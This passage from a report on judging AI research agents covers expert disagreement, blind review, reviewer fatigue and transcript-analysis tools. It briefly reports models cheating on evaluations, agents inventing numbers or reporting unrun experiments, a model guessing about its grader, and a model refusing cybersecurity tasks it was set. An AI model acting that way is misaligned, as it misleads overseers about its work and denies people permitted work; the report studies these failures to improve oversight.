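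Models did worse than the researchers who supplied the answers, but the gap between 60% and 77% isn't quite a fair comparison, because those researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs while each model worked alone. However, a reasoning model can use extra thinking time to consider opposing arguments, and Fable improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to think for longer.

Neither the researchers nor the models had ideal conditions. The researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes to discuss it, and the models didn't search the web. More reading time would probably remove some of the misunderstandings, but the differences in taste might stay just as large.

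The filter also discards most of the judgments. After the discussions, Baig and colleagues had 285 comparisons between two proposals for the same question, excluding ties. Only 58 were made with strong confidence, and only 18 of those also had a gap of two points. The filter selects for confident people as well as clear cases. Four of the ten researchers supplied none of the 92 answers and one supplied 38, so a model could gain a good deal on this benchmark by learning that one person's preferences.

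Keeping only the proposals that experts agree on may be especially likely to remove original ideas. In a hypothetical pool, half of the proposals are solid and familiar, and 80% of experts like each one. The other half are unusual, and experts split evenly on each one. If a team keeps only proposals on which three experts agree, it keeps 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the familiar ones but 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 25% of the unusual ones, so unusual proposals fall from half of the pool to about a third. The labels on the remaining unusual proposals are random, because three experts are as likely to all like such a proposal as to all dislike it.

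TASTE provides no direct evidence that its filter favors cautious proposals, and one result suggests the opposite. Baig and colleagues had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more tractable. The novelty judgments correlated positively with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), while the tractability judgments correlated negatively (−0.29 to −0.42). In the pairs that survived the filter, then, researchers tended to prefer the more novel and less tractable proposal, so the test does not simply measure caution.

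But those correlations cover only the proposals that passed the filter. Anyone with the full dataset could compare the novelty of the 50 proposals in the benchmark with the novelty of the 85 left out. Some originality was probably lost before the filter, because Baig and colleagues selected proposals partly for their similarity to ones that human researchers had written. They did this to raise quality, and they note that it reduced novelty. They also asked researchers to concentrate on preferences that an experienced researcher in the area "would agree with", which discourages unusual opinions.

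Baig and colleagues looked for agreement because human judgment, their only standard, is unclear when people disagree. This makes sense for testing basic competence, since a model that fails where most experts agree probably lacks it, but less sense for finding the best ideas. If developers choose training methods by how well the resulting models match labels that most experts agree on, the models may also learn the consensus and lose the contested directions. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so it is unlikely to have much of this effect by itself, but others could use the same method on a larger scale.

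A team can avoid much of the loss by publishing the contested cases as a separate set. A model would get an ordinary accuracy score on the cases where experts agree. On the contested cases, it would estimate what share of experts prefer each proposal and be scored on how close its estimates are.

### Reporting grades when tastes differ

The simplest improvement is to publish every grade. Suppose that five reviewers grade the agent's decision to start with worked explanations at 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0. The mean of 1.8 would make the choice look mediocre, although no reviewer thought it was. If some reviewers also grade the same decision twice, the team can report how many of the disagreements were stable. Trehan and Chopra similarly report how often each model chose the authors' option, stably preferred the alternative or changed its answer. They avoid the word "accuracy" because the authors' choice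 wasn't necessarily the best.

Asking reviewers what they value also helps. The two jailbreak researchers might both give the simple plan 5 for tractability and 1 for novelty, and the other plan 2 and 5. If the first researcher gives tractability 70% of the weight and novelty the rest, she scores the simple plan at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 and the other at 2.9. If her partner gives tractability 30%, he scores them at 2.2 and 4.1. They agree on every score but rank the plans in opposite orders. Separate scores with stated weights would show why, which an overall score would hide.

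When several reviewers share priorities, the team can report their grades under a named school of thought, such as "basics first" or "novelty first". A developer could then see that one school likes an agent's choices and the other dislikes them, and decide whether that is acceptable. But with only ten reviewers, someone looking for schools will find them even in random scores. The team should therefore define the schools before anyone grades, based on what reviewers say they value. It should then check that members of a school agree with each other more than with outsiders on new proposals.

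Disagreements about facts allow a better test, because reviewers can register predictions. One reviewer might give a 70% chance that worked explanations add at least 2 points, and another a 20% chance. After a large enough experiment, the team can calculate a Brier score for each prediction, as Kanke did for agents' forecasts. After a few dozen predictions, the team would know whose expectations to trust on which subjects. Until then, it can match reviewers to their narrower areas of expertise, as Baig and colleagues recommend.

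The later check has to suit the prediction. Wang and colleagues score a proposal by how closely it resembles the most similar paper in a collection from the following year. This takes little effort and needs no experts, but they concede that it favours mainstream directions and can unfairly penalise an original idea that nobody took up. They also had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals. One, a new way of prompting a model, solved 50 of 100 competition mathematics problems, compared with 48 for the best existing method they tried. They report this as a gain of 4.17%, but a difference of two problems wouldn't settle a disagreement between reviewers.

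A team that carries out only the proposals its reviewers agree on won't learn who was right about the contested ones. It could set aside part of its budget for these, choose among them at random, and record each reviewer's prediction before the work begins.

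## Hiding whether a human or an AI did the work

Reviewers who disagree about research directions may still share a prejudice for or against AI, and adding more reviewers won't average it out. A team can guard against this by *blinding*, which means hiding facts that could sway a reviewer's grade. To hide authorship, the team collects records of people and agents working on similar problems, removes the names and shuffles the records together. Reviewers then grade every record with the same rubric.

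The pile also provides a human baseline. In the hypothetical medical-questions project, the agent's consequence-weighted score was 1.45 out of 3. If experienced researchers with the same six days and budget average 1.5, the agent is doing about as well as they are, even though its score looks poor on its own. Kirgis and colleagues, whose reviews weren't blind, had no such baseline, and they regard blind review as a complement to their own method.

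Reviewers' prejudice about AI matters most when their scores are used to compare AI agents with people. If a reviewer takes 0.3 points off all AI work, the ranking of two agents stays the same, but the gap between agents and people changes by 0.3 points.

### What an AI label does to a grade

Researchers measure this prejudice by showing people or models the same text with different labels. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 submissions to the ICLR conference in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. They replaced only each paper's statement on how AI was used, and six AI reviewers rated each version from 0 to 10.

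Stating that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. The drop ranged from 0.11 to 0.48 points, depending on the reviewer and how it gave its rating. When the statement credited AI with everything, all six reviewers lowered their ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

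Even a small penalty can change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, then changed one accepted paper at a time from disclosing no AI use to disclosing an agent. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer, giving a rating without a written review, the average penalty was only 0.19 points. But the rejection rate among these papers was 18 percentage points higher with the changed disclosure than with a second review alone.

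Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether a label saying whether a human or an AI did the work is enough by itself to change a human reviewer's rating. Experiments with people have mostly used other kinds of text, and their results are mixed. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), judges of literary style were 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose a text when it was labelled as human. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), readers in the UK considered an article less accurate when it carried an AI label. But Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no systematic change in the average ratings that 254 people gave to very short stories. Those readers assumed that the stories labelled as human had taken far longer to write, and readers who inferred more effort enjoyed a story more. Someone grading a research log might likewise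 give a person credit for hard work that they wouldn't give an agent.

The closest evidence from experts concerns abstracts of machine learning papers. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had 69 readers with relevant expertise rate human-written, AI-written and AI-edited versions. Some readers knew how each version was written, and others had to guess. According to Leysen and colleagues, the readers who knew gave higher ratings to all three versions, including the AI-written one. The others couldn't reliably identify the source, but their beliefs about it affected their ratings, and they preferred abstracts they thought were human-written.

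In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts before reviewers judged them. Editors who knew that an abstract came from an AI had marginally less confidence in it at first. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the abstracts that editors knew were written by an AI and 73.6% of those they knew were written by a human, but the difference wasn't significant.

These results suggest that removing the label isn't enough, because readers form their own beliefs about whether a human or an AI did the work. They don't show whether a label would raise or lower an expert's grade for a research log, or by how much.

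Reviewers may also benefit from knowing that an agent did the work, since most of the AI-written papers in Welleck's study failed an integrity check, which is good reason to check an agent's numbers. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence more closely, and that lowering the grade for the disclosure alone is a bias. A team can keep its reviewers blinded and still get this scrutiny by having them check the numbers in every record.

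### Blind review of research proposals

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), the blind comparison that supplied the ideas for *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, shows how much work it takes to hide whether a human or an AI wrote even a short document. In the study, 49 experts each proposed a project on prompting language models, and an AI agent wrote proposals on the same topics. All the proposals followed one template, with fields for the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them all in one style, and the first author checked that the human ones had kept their content.

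In a small test, experts could tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In the main study, 79 reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel. The AI ideas also seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm this.

The weakest part of this method is the test of the disguise, because a small number of guesses gives only a rough estimate of how well the disguise worked. If half of 20 guesses were correct, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be about 27% to 73%. The manual check covered only the human proposals, so the rewriting could have improved or damaged the AI ones without anyone noticing.

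A later study had much less success in hiding the source. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write research proposals using only literature from before 2026. Eleven people with reviewing experience then graded 96 of these proposals and 96 papers from 2026, with two reviews for each document. They saw a title, an abstract and a summary under five standard headings, and also said whether they thought the document was a real paper, AI-generated or unclear. Reviewers judged 86% of the AI proposals to be AI-generated, but also 39% of the human papers. These are the average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

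| Criterion | 2026 papers | AI proposals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 10.9 |

Some of the gap is due to one weak model, Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals averaged 22.5 overall, compared with 41.8 for the other five models together. Reviewers also didn't always give low scores to proposals they recognized as AI-generated. They judged 87.5% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals to be AI-generated, but scored them higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution.

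The standard headings didn't hide much because the reviewers could also read the abstracts. Published abstracts normally report results, which a proposal can't do because it only describes a plan. A reviewer who reads that a method worked will expect it to succeed, which may be why the gap in expected success was the largest. Si, Yang and Hashimoto avoided this problem by having both the humans and the AI write proposals.

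Some guesses counted as wrong may also be partly right, because Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers wrote some of the 2026 papers with help from AI.

### Testing whether the blinding worked

The team can check whether reviewers recognized the source of each record by asking them to guess whether a human or an AI did the work. Reviewers should guess after they submit their grades, because asking earlier would make them think about authorship while grading. The team should offer "can't tell" as an answer and ask which clue led to each guess.

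Suppose that a pile contains 20 human and 20 AI records, and that a different reviewer grades each one from 0 to 3. Everyone in this invented example ventures a guess:

| | Reviewer guesses human | Reviewer guesses AI | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | 12 records, mean grade 2.2 | 8 records, mean grade 1.8 | 20 records, mean grade 2.04 |
| AI record | 6 records, mean grade 2.1 | 14 records, mean grade 1.6 | 20 records, mean grade 1.75 |

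The reviewers guessed correctly for 26 of the 40 records, or 65%. Random guessing would do at least this well only about 4% of the time, so the records probably still contained clues to whether a human or an AI did the work.

Human records scored 0.29 points higher than AI records overall (2.04 versus 1.75), but only 0.1 points higher among records that reviewers guessed were human and 0.2 points higher among those they guessed were AI. Comparing records that drew the same guess therefore removes about half of the gap. Reviewers gave lower grades when they guessed "AI", by 0.4 points for human records and 0.5 points for AI records, so their guesses predicted grades better than the true source did.

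This pattern could come from prejudice, but reviewers may also have guessed "AI" because the work was bad. In that case, comparing only records with the same guess would hide part of a real difference in quality. The clues reviewers report can help distinguish these explanations, since "the phrasing sounded like a chatbot" suggests prejudice and "the test was far too small" suggests a guess based on quality. For a firmer answer, the team could give two groups of reviewers the same record with different labels, as Leysen and colleagues did, and tell everyone the truth afterwards.

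The share of correct guesses can be misleading if reviewers favour one answer or often choose "can't tell". A better measure is how much more often they guess "AI" for AI records than for human ones. If the blinding works, the difference should be close to zero. In Zhong and colleagues' study, reviewers guessed "AI" for 86.5% of AI records and 39.1% of human ones, a difference of 47.4 percentage points, so the blinding clearly failed.

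That difference also helps to show how much of a score gap prejudice could explain. If taking a document to be AI-generated lowers its score by a fixed number of points, then:

gap due to prejudice = penalty × (share of AI work judged AI − share of human work judged AI)

The penalty would have to be 10.9/0.474 = 23 points to produce the whole 10.9-point gap in the overall rating. That is more than one level on the reviewers' six-level scale. For expected success, the penalty would have to be 43 points, or nearly two levels on a five-level scale. Leysen and colleagues tested AI reviewers, and the largest penalty they found for disclosing an agent was 0.73 points out of 10, when the statement named ChatGPT. That is equivalent to about 7 points in the overall rating and would explain only about 3.5 points of the gap. Human reviewers may react more strongly than AI reviewers, but prejudice is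 unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### People and models directing the same coding agent

The record of a whole project contains many more clues to whether a human or an AI did the work than a proposal does. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn removed some of these clues by having 24 human experts and 20 models describe their experiments to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent ran the experiments and reported the results without interpreting them. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell the agent whether it was working for a human or a model. One monitor rejected descriptions so vague that the agent would have had to make research decisions itself, and another rejected reports that suggested what to try next.

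Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computation or 120 hours in total, whichever came first. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each task became the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that baseline with 2.3 times less computation. With the full budget, its improvement over a simple starting solution was 1.14 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31).

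These results measure outcomes, and no panel of experts graded the decisions. The blinding applied only to the coding agent, to stop it from treating people and models differently. Both groups produced experiment descriptions and reports in the same format, so reviewers could in principle grade them shuffled together. Outsiders would struggle to do this because Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private so that future models can't train on them.

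Reviewers of that pile could still pick up clues from how people and models behaved:

| Average per run | Best human attempt on each task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments proposed | 48.8 | 23.6 | 25.3 |
| Experiments rejected by the monitor | 5.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Experiments cancelled | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

About 10% of the experts' rejected descriptions were unfinished texts they submitted by accident. All 24 experts asked questions about the coding agent's progress, with a median of 28, while models asked any in only 69% of their runs, with a median of 4 in those runs. Claude Fable 5.1 speculated about a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of the 16 runs that Jaffe and Sherburn checked for this.

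Some clues to whether a human or an AI did the work are also evidence of judgment. In the strongest human runs, the researchers first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A reviewer might identify the human record by this habit, but the team can't remove the evidence of it without hiding one of the best decisions in the record.

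### What a disguise removes from the log

The writing is often the most obvious clue to whether a human or an AI did the work. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five frequent users judged with high accuracy which of 60 articles were AI-generated, as half of them were, while people without that experience did little better than chance. Experts who review agents' work probably resemble the frequent users.

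A team can have a language model **rewrite every log in one style**, but this may change how confident the author seems. In the medical-questions project, the agent wrote that the hypothesis was false after a test that was too small to show this. If the rewritten log says only that explanations "did not improve accuracy in this test", it hides the mistake and will probably raise the agent's grade for interpreting the evidence. In the 2024 study, the first author could check every human proposal for such changes, but thousands of messages would be hard to check. The team could instead have one group grade a sample of decisions from the original text and another grade the same sample from the rewritten text. If the average grades differ, the rewriting may have removed evidence, but the first group may also have recognised the source.

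*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) converts agents' logs from several benchmarks into a different standard format before scoring them. Each log becomes a set of linked claims, actions and results, each with an exact excerpt from the log. The excerpts preserve evidence that rewriting can destroy, but they also preserve the prose style.

Reviewers can also easily spot differences in pace and idle time. People sleep and take weekends off, while an agent can produce a long plan within a minute and continue all night. Removing the timestamps hides this, but also keeps reviewers from judging when the agent gave up an idea and how well it used its time. For example, they couldn't see how early the alarm agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran out of approaches. The team can restore most of this information by showing what share of the time and computing budget remained at each decision.

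Agents usually leave much more text than people do. If the team cuts every record to a similar length, the cuts may remove the alternatives the agent considered and the checks that found nothing wrong. A careful agent could then look the same as one that went straight to its first idea.

A common interface like the one in TasteVal hides each researcher's code and tools. It also hides whether a researcher would have inspected the code after a surprising result, since nobody directing the experiments in TasteVal could see the code. The interface can also change how a researcher works. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 do its own coding, it ran about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. It used computation about as efficiently in both set-ups, so an outcome score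 would not show these differences.

The team can correct superficial errors, such as a person's typing mistakes, with little loss. It shouldn't correct research errors, such as an agent reporting an experiment it never ran, because reviewers need to see them even when they suggest whether a human or an AI did the work.

No disguise will be complete, so a sensible compromise is to have reviewers grade single decisions with the source hidden, instead of full logs. For each decision, reviewers would see the question, the results so far, the remaining budget, the chosen next step and a short reason for it. This works well with cutting off the record before the result. Reviewers would still guess the source of some decisions, and the team would analyse the grades according to those guesses, as before.

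### Why comparable human logs are scarce

No published study appears to have had experts grade complete research logs from both people and AI agents without knowing which were which. One obstacle is that people rarely leave such logs. *Open-Endedness Bench* notes that a human project usually leaves a paper showing the path that worked, and that even a careful lab notebook records only part of the reasoning.

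Existing collections of human research "trajectories" don't fill this gap. For AutoHRS, Si and colleagues assembled 456 of them from 152 published papers, covering each paper's idea, experiment design and write-up. Each trajectory pairs a starting input with the version the researchers published, so it can't show the order in which they tried things or the dead ends they left out. Gong and colleagues' Git histories include some abandoned code, but often not the reason it was abandoned.

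It's also becoming hard to find human work done without AI. Leysen and colleagues read the AI-use statements in 160 ICLR submissions, and none reported working without AI. In 24 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own. A team that wants a human baseline must therefore choose between banning AI assistance with research decisions, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, and letting people work with their usual tools. A ban makes it clearer whose judgment the reviewers are grading, but the experts doing the work may do worse than they normally would.

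A team could create comparable logs by having people and agents work through the same interface and explain each decision in a sentence or two. Having to give reasons may make people more careful than usual, so the agents would be compared with researchers who know that someone will read their notes. Reviewers would see only these short explanations, not the longer reasoning in the agent's log, so they might miss cases where the agent's stated reason wasn't the real one.

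## Reading very long transcripts: fatigue, reading order and software aids

A reviewer who wants the agent's full reasoning has to look in the log, and many logs are now too long for one person to read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the alarm question from the shadow evaluations. The agent and its subagents produced about 13 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take roughly 650 hours. The subagents wrote 89% of the text, but even the main agent's share would take about 70 hours.

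Few of those hours would bear on research judgment. The agent spent a long stretch at the start sorting out permissions and tools, and most of its later text concerned drafting and reviewing the paper. A reviewer has to stay alert through a lot of routine material to catch the few choices that mattered.

### What is known about tired experts

Radiologists have a similar problem, since they look for rare abnormalities in large numbers of mostly normal images. Krupinski and colleagues asked 40 radiologists and trainees to look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before a day of clinical work and once after, according to the review *Fatigue in radiology*. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Late in the day, they also took longer to examine the images and to first look at a fracture, according to *Human Factors and Human-Computer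 Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*.

Long shifts may have a larger effect. *Errors in Radiology* cites a study of trainees on 12-hour overnight shifts, in which 29% of all errors occurred in the last two hours, or 17% of the shift. This comparison depends on how many images the trainees read in those hours.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes, however, that studies from the 1970s and 1980s conflict, and some found no change in performance late in the day. At the hospital in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected junior radiologists' emergency reports no more often at night than during the day. The night staff handled about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 in the daytime, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Workload and rest may therefore matter as much as the time of day.

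Breast screening provides the largest test of reading order. In England, two readers examine each batch of mammograms, usually in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same cases. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, studied the records of seven readers and more than 170,000 cases. Readers recalled 2.3% more women for further tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

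A randomised trial then had the second reader take each batch in the opposite order. Its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, predicted that if the two readers were tired at different points, they would disagree more often, and that the extra disagreements would lead to more cancers being detected. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published the results in 2016. The trial covered more than a million women, and reversing the order made no significant difference to the number of cancers detected.

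That result is evidence that reading order alone makes little difference. Experts may still tire, but not enough within one batch for its order to matter.

Reading a log also differs from reading mammograms because each mammogram is a separate case that takes little time, while later parts of a log depend on earlier ones. A tired reviewer may forget an earlier result that makes a later choice look foolish. However, grading could also improve with practice, since a reviewer understands the project better by the tenth hour than in the first. Nobody appears to have tested whether experts grade agents' decisions differently after several hours of reading.

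### Where to start reading

People who use agents rarely read a whole log from start to finish. Of the 14 researchers in a study by Suh and colleagues, 13 said they usually skim a run's outputs and focus on what seems important, and only two read the outputs in order. There seems to be no experiment comparing ways for experts to read agents' logs, but each of the obvious methods has predictable weaknesses.

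A reviewer who reads the **write-up first** lists its main claims and then looks in the log for the experiments behind them. This is a quick way to understand the project and works well for finding conclusions the results don't support. But the reviewer knows the outcome before reading the log, and has no reason to look for a decision the paper leaves out, such as dropping worked explanations in the medical-questions project.

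Reading the **log first** means starting from the task and noting, at each choice, what the agent knew and how much time it had left. Only this method fits naturally with grading from truncated records. It helps reviewers find abandoned ideas and judge when the agent gave them up. But it is slow, and a reviewer who runs out of time or attention will have examined the opening days more carefully than the last ones. After hours of reading the agent's explanations, the reviewer may start to accept them, as the models did in the study of senior researchers' corrections.

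A reviewer can also work **backwards from a claim**. For the reported gain of 1.5 points, the reviewer would find the table it came from, then the output file, the command that produced the file, and the choice of test. A missing link may mean that the agent invented a number or picked the best of several runs. Pilditch and colleagues did something similar when they looked up all 46 references in the agent's paper. They couldn't confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human researchers' paper. A reference that can't be confirmed isn't necessarily fake, but it is worth checking. Working backwards misses ideas that never led to a claim, and it encourages hindsight bias because the reviewer follows only the path that led to the result.

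**Sampling random windows** gives a fair estimate of how common a problem is. If a reviewer reads 40 random stretches of a log and finds an unsupported conclusion in 6, the estimated rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. But a reviewer who reads a random tenth of the log has about a one in ten chance of seeing any particular decision, and may misjudge decisions that depend on earlier pages they haven't read.

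Random windows also tend to land on whatever the agent wrote most about. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, writing and reviewing the paper accounted for about 10.7 million of 14.5 million tokens of new work. Devising solutions took only about 22,000, so windows drawn evenly from all the text would nearly always miss it. Drawing a fixed number from each day or stage would cover the project better.

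The last option is to **search for known signs of failure**, such as "no improvement", "skip for now" or a very small sample size. One researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues discovered by accident that the agent had used 20 samples instead of 2,000. A search for sample sizes could have found this in seconds. Searches can't find a mistake nobody thought to search for, or an experiment the agent never considered. They can also make an agent look worse than it is, because the reviewer sees the suspicious passages without the careful work around them.

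It makes sense for reviewers to read the log in order and grade each decision before reading past it. They can then read the paper and trace its main claims back through the log. Searches and randomly chosen passages are more useful for checking what this reading missed.

### Planning the sessions

The radiology studies don't measure how long an expert can read logs well, so any limit is partly a guess. A team could start with sessions of 90 minutes, no more than two a day, with at least an hour between them, and adjust these limits if the grades drift.

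Reviewers have to read the decisions within a log in order, since someone who reads day four first will know what happened on day one. But the team can shuffle the order of the logs for each reviewer. If two reviewers read the same set, one can read the logs in the opposite order from the other. The mammography trial gives little reason to expect better grades from this, but it prevents one agent's logs from always being read when reviewers are freshest.

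To detect drift in reviewers' grading, the team has each reviewer grade a few decisions twice, at least a week apart, once at the start of a session and once at the end of one. The team picks decisions that reviewers can understand from a short excerpt. Half of the reviewers do the start-of-session grading first and half do it second, so that familiarity with the excerpt doesn't look like fatigue.

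Suppose that eight reviewers grade five such decisions twice, and that their end-of-session grades are 0.3 points lower on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the 40 pairs are independent, then:

standard error = 0.8 / √40 ≈ 0.13

95% interval = −0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or about −0.55 to −0.05

So the reviewers probably become harsher as a session goes on. Five pairs from one reviewer would have a standard error of about 0.36, too large to show whether that person's grading had drifted. Fatigue can also make grades more erratic without making them harsher, which the average would not show, so the team should also compare the spread of the grades.

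### Atlas and the decision tree

Better software might reduce the amount of searching a reviewer has to do. Suh and colleagues built Atlas for researchers who come back to a finished run that they didn't watch. Their twelve interviewees estimated how long their agents' runs typically last and how long it takes to make sense of one:

| Longest typical run | People | Time spent making sense of a run |
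|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 5 | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| 8 hours | 4 | 30 minutes to more than 2 hours |
| More than 19 hours | 2 | More than 2 hours |

Reading time seems to grow much more slowly than run length, although the answers are rough and have no upper limit for the longest runs. People with overnight runs presumably examine a smaller share of what their agents did. Some of them found serious errors only because a result looked odd. One interviewee traced a suspicious result to one wrong condition in the code, which had invalidated the whole experiment.

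Atlas shows a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn by the agent, and the branches show the directions it pursued, deferred or ruled out, with its reasons. Clicking a node opens a card that explains what the agent did, how that was meant to serve the goal, and which papers, hypotheses or experiments came out of it. A reader can step through the turns in order or start from a finding and follow links back to the decision behind it.

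To test the design, Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers submit two questions each from their own work. An agent spent an average of 84 minutes investigating each question. Each participant then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. Half used Atlas first. The tasks included finding a decision they would have made differently and choosing a next step. The standard workspace contained the same information about rejected directions, but readers had to find it in the agent's running commentary.

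| Measure | Standard workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency of decisions (1 to 7, median) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1 to 7, median) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, median, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All three differences are statistically significant, and 13 of the 14 participants preferred Atlas overall. Eight treated the deferred and rejected directions as a list of things they might try next. Three found it easier to stay oriented in the standard workspace, mostly because Atlas was new to them.

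These are all self-reports. Nobody checked whether participants understood the agent's decisions correctly or found more of its mistakes, and Suh and colleagues say the study doesn't establish better accuracy or research. A tidy tree could make readers feel well informed while they miss the same errors as before. The study could have tested this by planting a known mistake in each run and counting how many readers found it.

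The tree is also built from the agent's own account of its choices. Atlas instructs the agent to end some turns by stating what it decided, deferred and ruled out. A choice the agent made without noticing, such as testing on too few questions, may not appear as a branch. The instructions ask for two or three deferred alternatives unless only one path is plausible, so the agent may have added some branches just to meet this requirement. A reviewer can use the tree to see which choices the agent thought it was making, but still needs the log to find the others.

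### Language models as first readers

Evaluators also use language models to read transcripts before people do. In an early example, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each attempted 71 tasks ten times per task.

The researchers began by reading some failed attempts from ten tasks. They noticed that certain models refused to do the work or gave up partway, so they counted how often this happened using keyword searches and a language model that labelled messages. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's own messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that," so its score on those attempts did not measure its ability.

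People found the problem, and software then measured how widespread it was. UK AISI acknowledged that its readers had no fixed rules for choosing transcripts or recording what they saw. The language model labeled messages one at a time, without the surrounding context, and the researchers assumed its labels were accurate without checking them.

The institute has since built Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. The tool runs *scanners*, which are small programs that take part of a transcript and return a structured answer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes one scanner that finds missing commands by matching a text pattern, and another that has a language model read every message and report whether the agent refused the task. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading some transcripts by hand before designing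 a scanner, then checking the scanner's answers against human labels. It suggests that subjective questions may need labels from several people.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the same guidance. It had already used similar tools to find cases of models cheating on evaluations, as its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains. Cheating and refusals are easier to define than poor research judgment. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) comes a little closer to assessing judgment, with a scanner that checks whether a model's final answer follows from its reasoning. The scanner's instructions distinguish ideas that a model only explores from those it settles on. They also forbid the scanner to judge whether the answer is true, so a bad conclusion from a bad test could pass.

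*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared Inspect Scout scanners with human raters and found that the two broadly agreed but were not equivalent. It recommends using scanners to flag suspicious transcripts and decide where to direct limited human attention.

Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues built on top of Inspect Scout, is one such tool. In one research log, it used a language model to give each of the main agent's 580 outputs a single label for the kind of research activity it contained. The software then placed the labels on a timeline with the subagents' work, the operator's messages and the amount of text produced, and linked each label to its source. Only 2 outputs were labelled as forming a hypothesis, both after the agent had proposed its detector, while 56 were labelled as reflecting.

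An expert could use this timeline to go straight to the few places where the agent considered a new idea. However, each output could have only one main label, so the timeline might miss a hypothesis in the middle of a debugging message. The model labelled each output five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of outputs. It was least consistent on reflection and on interpreting evidence, the activities a reviewer of research judgment would most want to find. Pilditch and colleagues stress that consistent labels can still be wrong, and they had no independent human labels to compare with the model's.

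### How many errors the models catch

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether language models detect errors in the work of research agents. They had a model insert one error, such as a misread source or a pointless search, into each record of an agent searching the web and writing a report. Two people with graduate-level expertise checked that every altered version contained the intended error and no other serious one. A judge model then scored the original and the altered version separately, and its judgment counted as correct only if the original scored higher.

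The best judge got 45.7% of cases right for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in the final report. A judge that picked between the two versions at random would be right half the time. But equal scores count as misses, and some models were right close to 0% of the time, so the judges probably gave many pairs the same score because they hadn't noticed the error.

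GPT-5.4's accuracy on errors in reasoning rose from 37.1% when it scored whole records to 55.7% when it scored individual steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. Scoring whole records worked better for faults that depend on context, such as shallow reflection or drifting off the topic. This is consistent with the argument for grading both single decisions and the whole project. Accuracy also dropped when a judge had to pick the original from among several flawed versions, especially when the records were long.

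The judges assessed web research, not experiments, and newer models may do better. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The results are still a good reason to measure how many errors a model misses before letting it read on an expert's behalf.

### Anthropic's model-rated index

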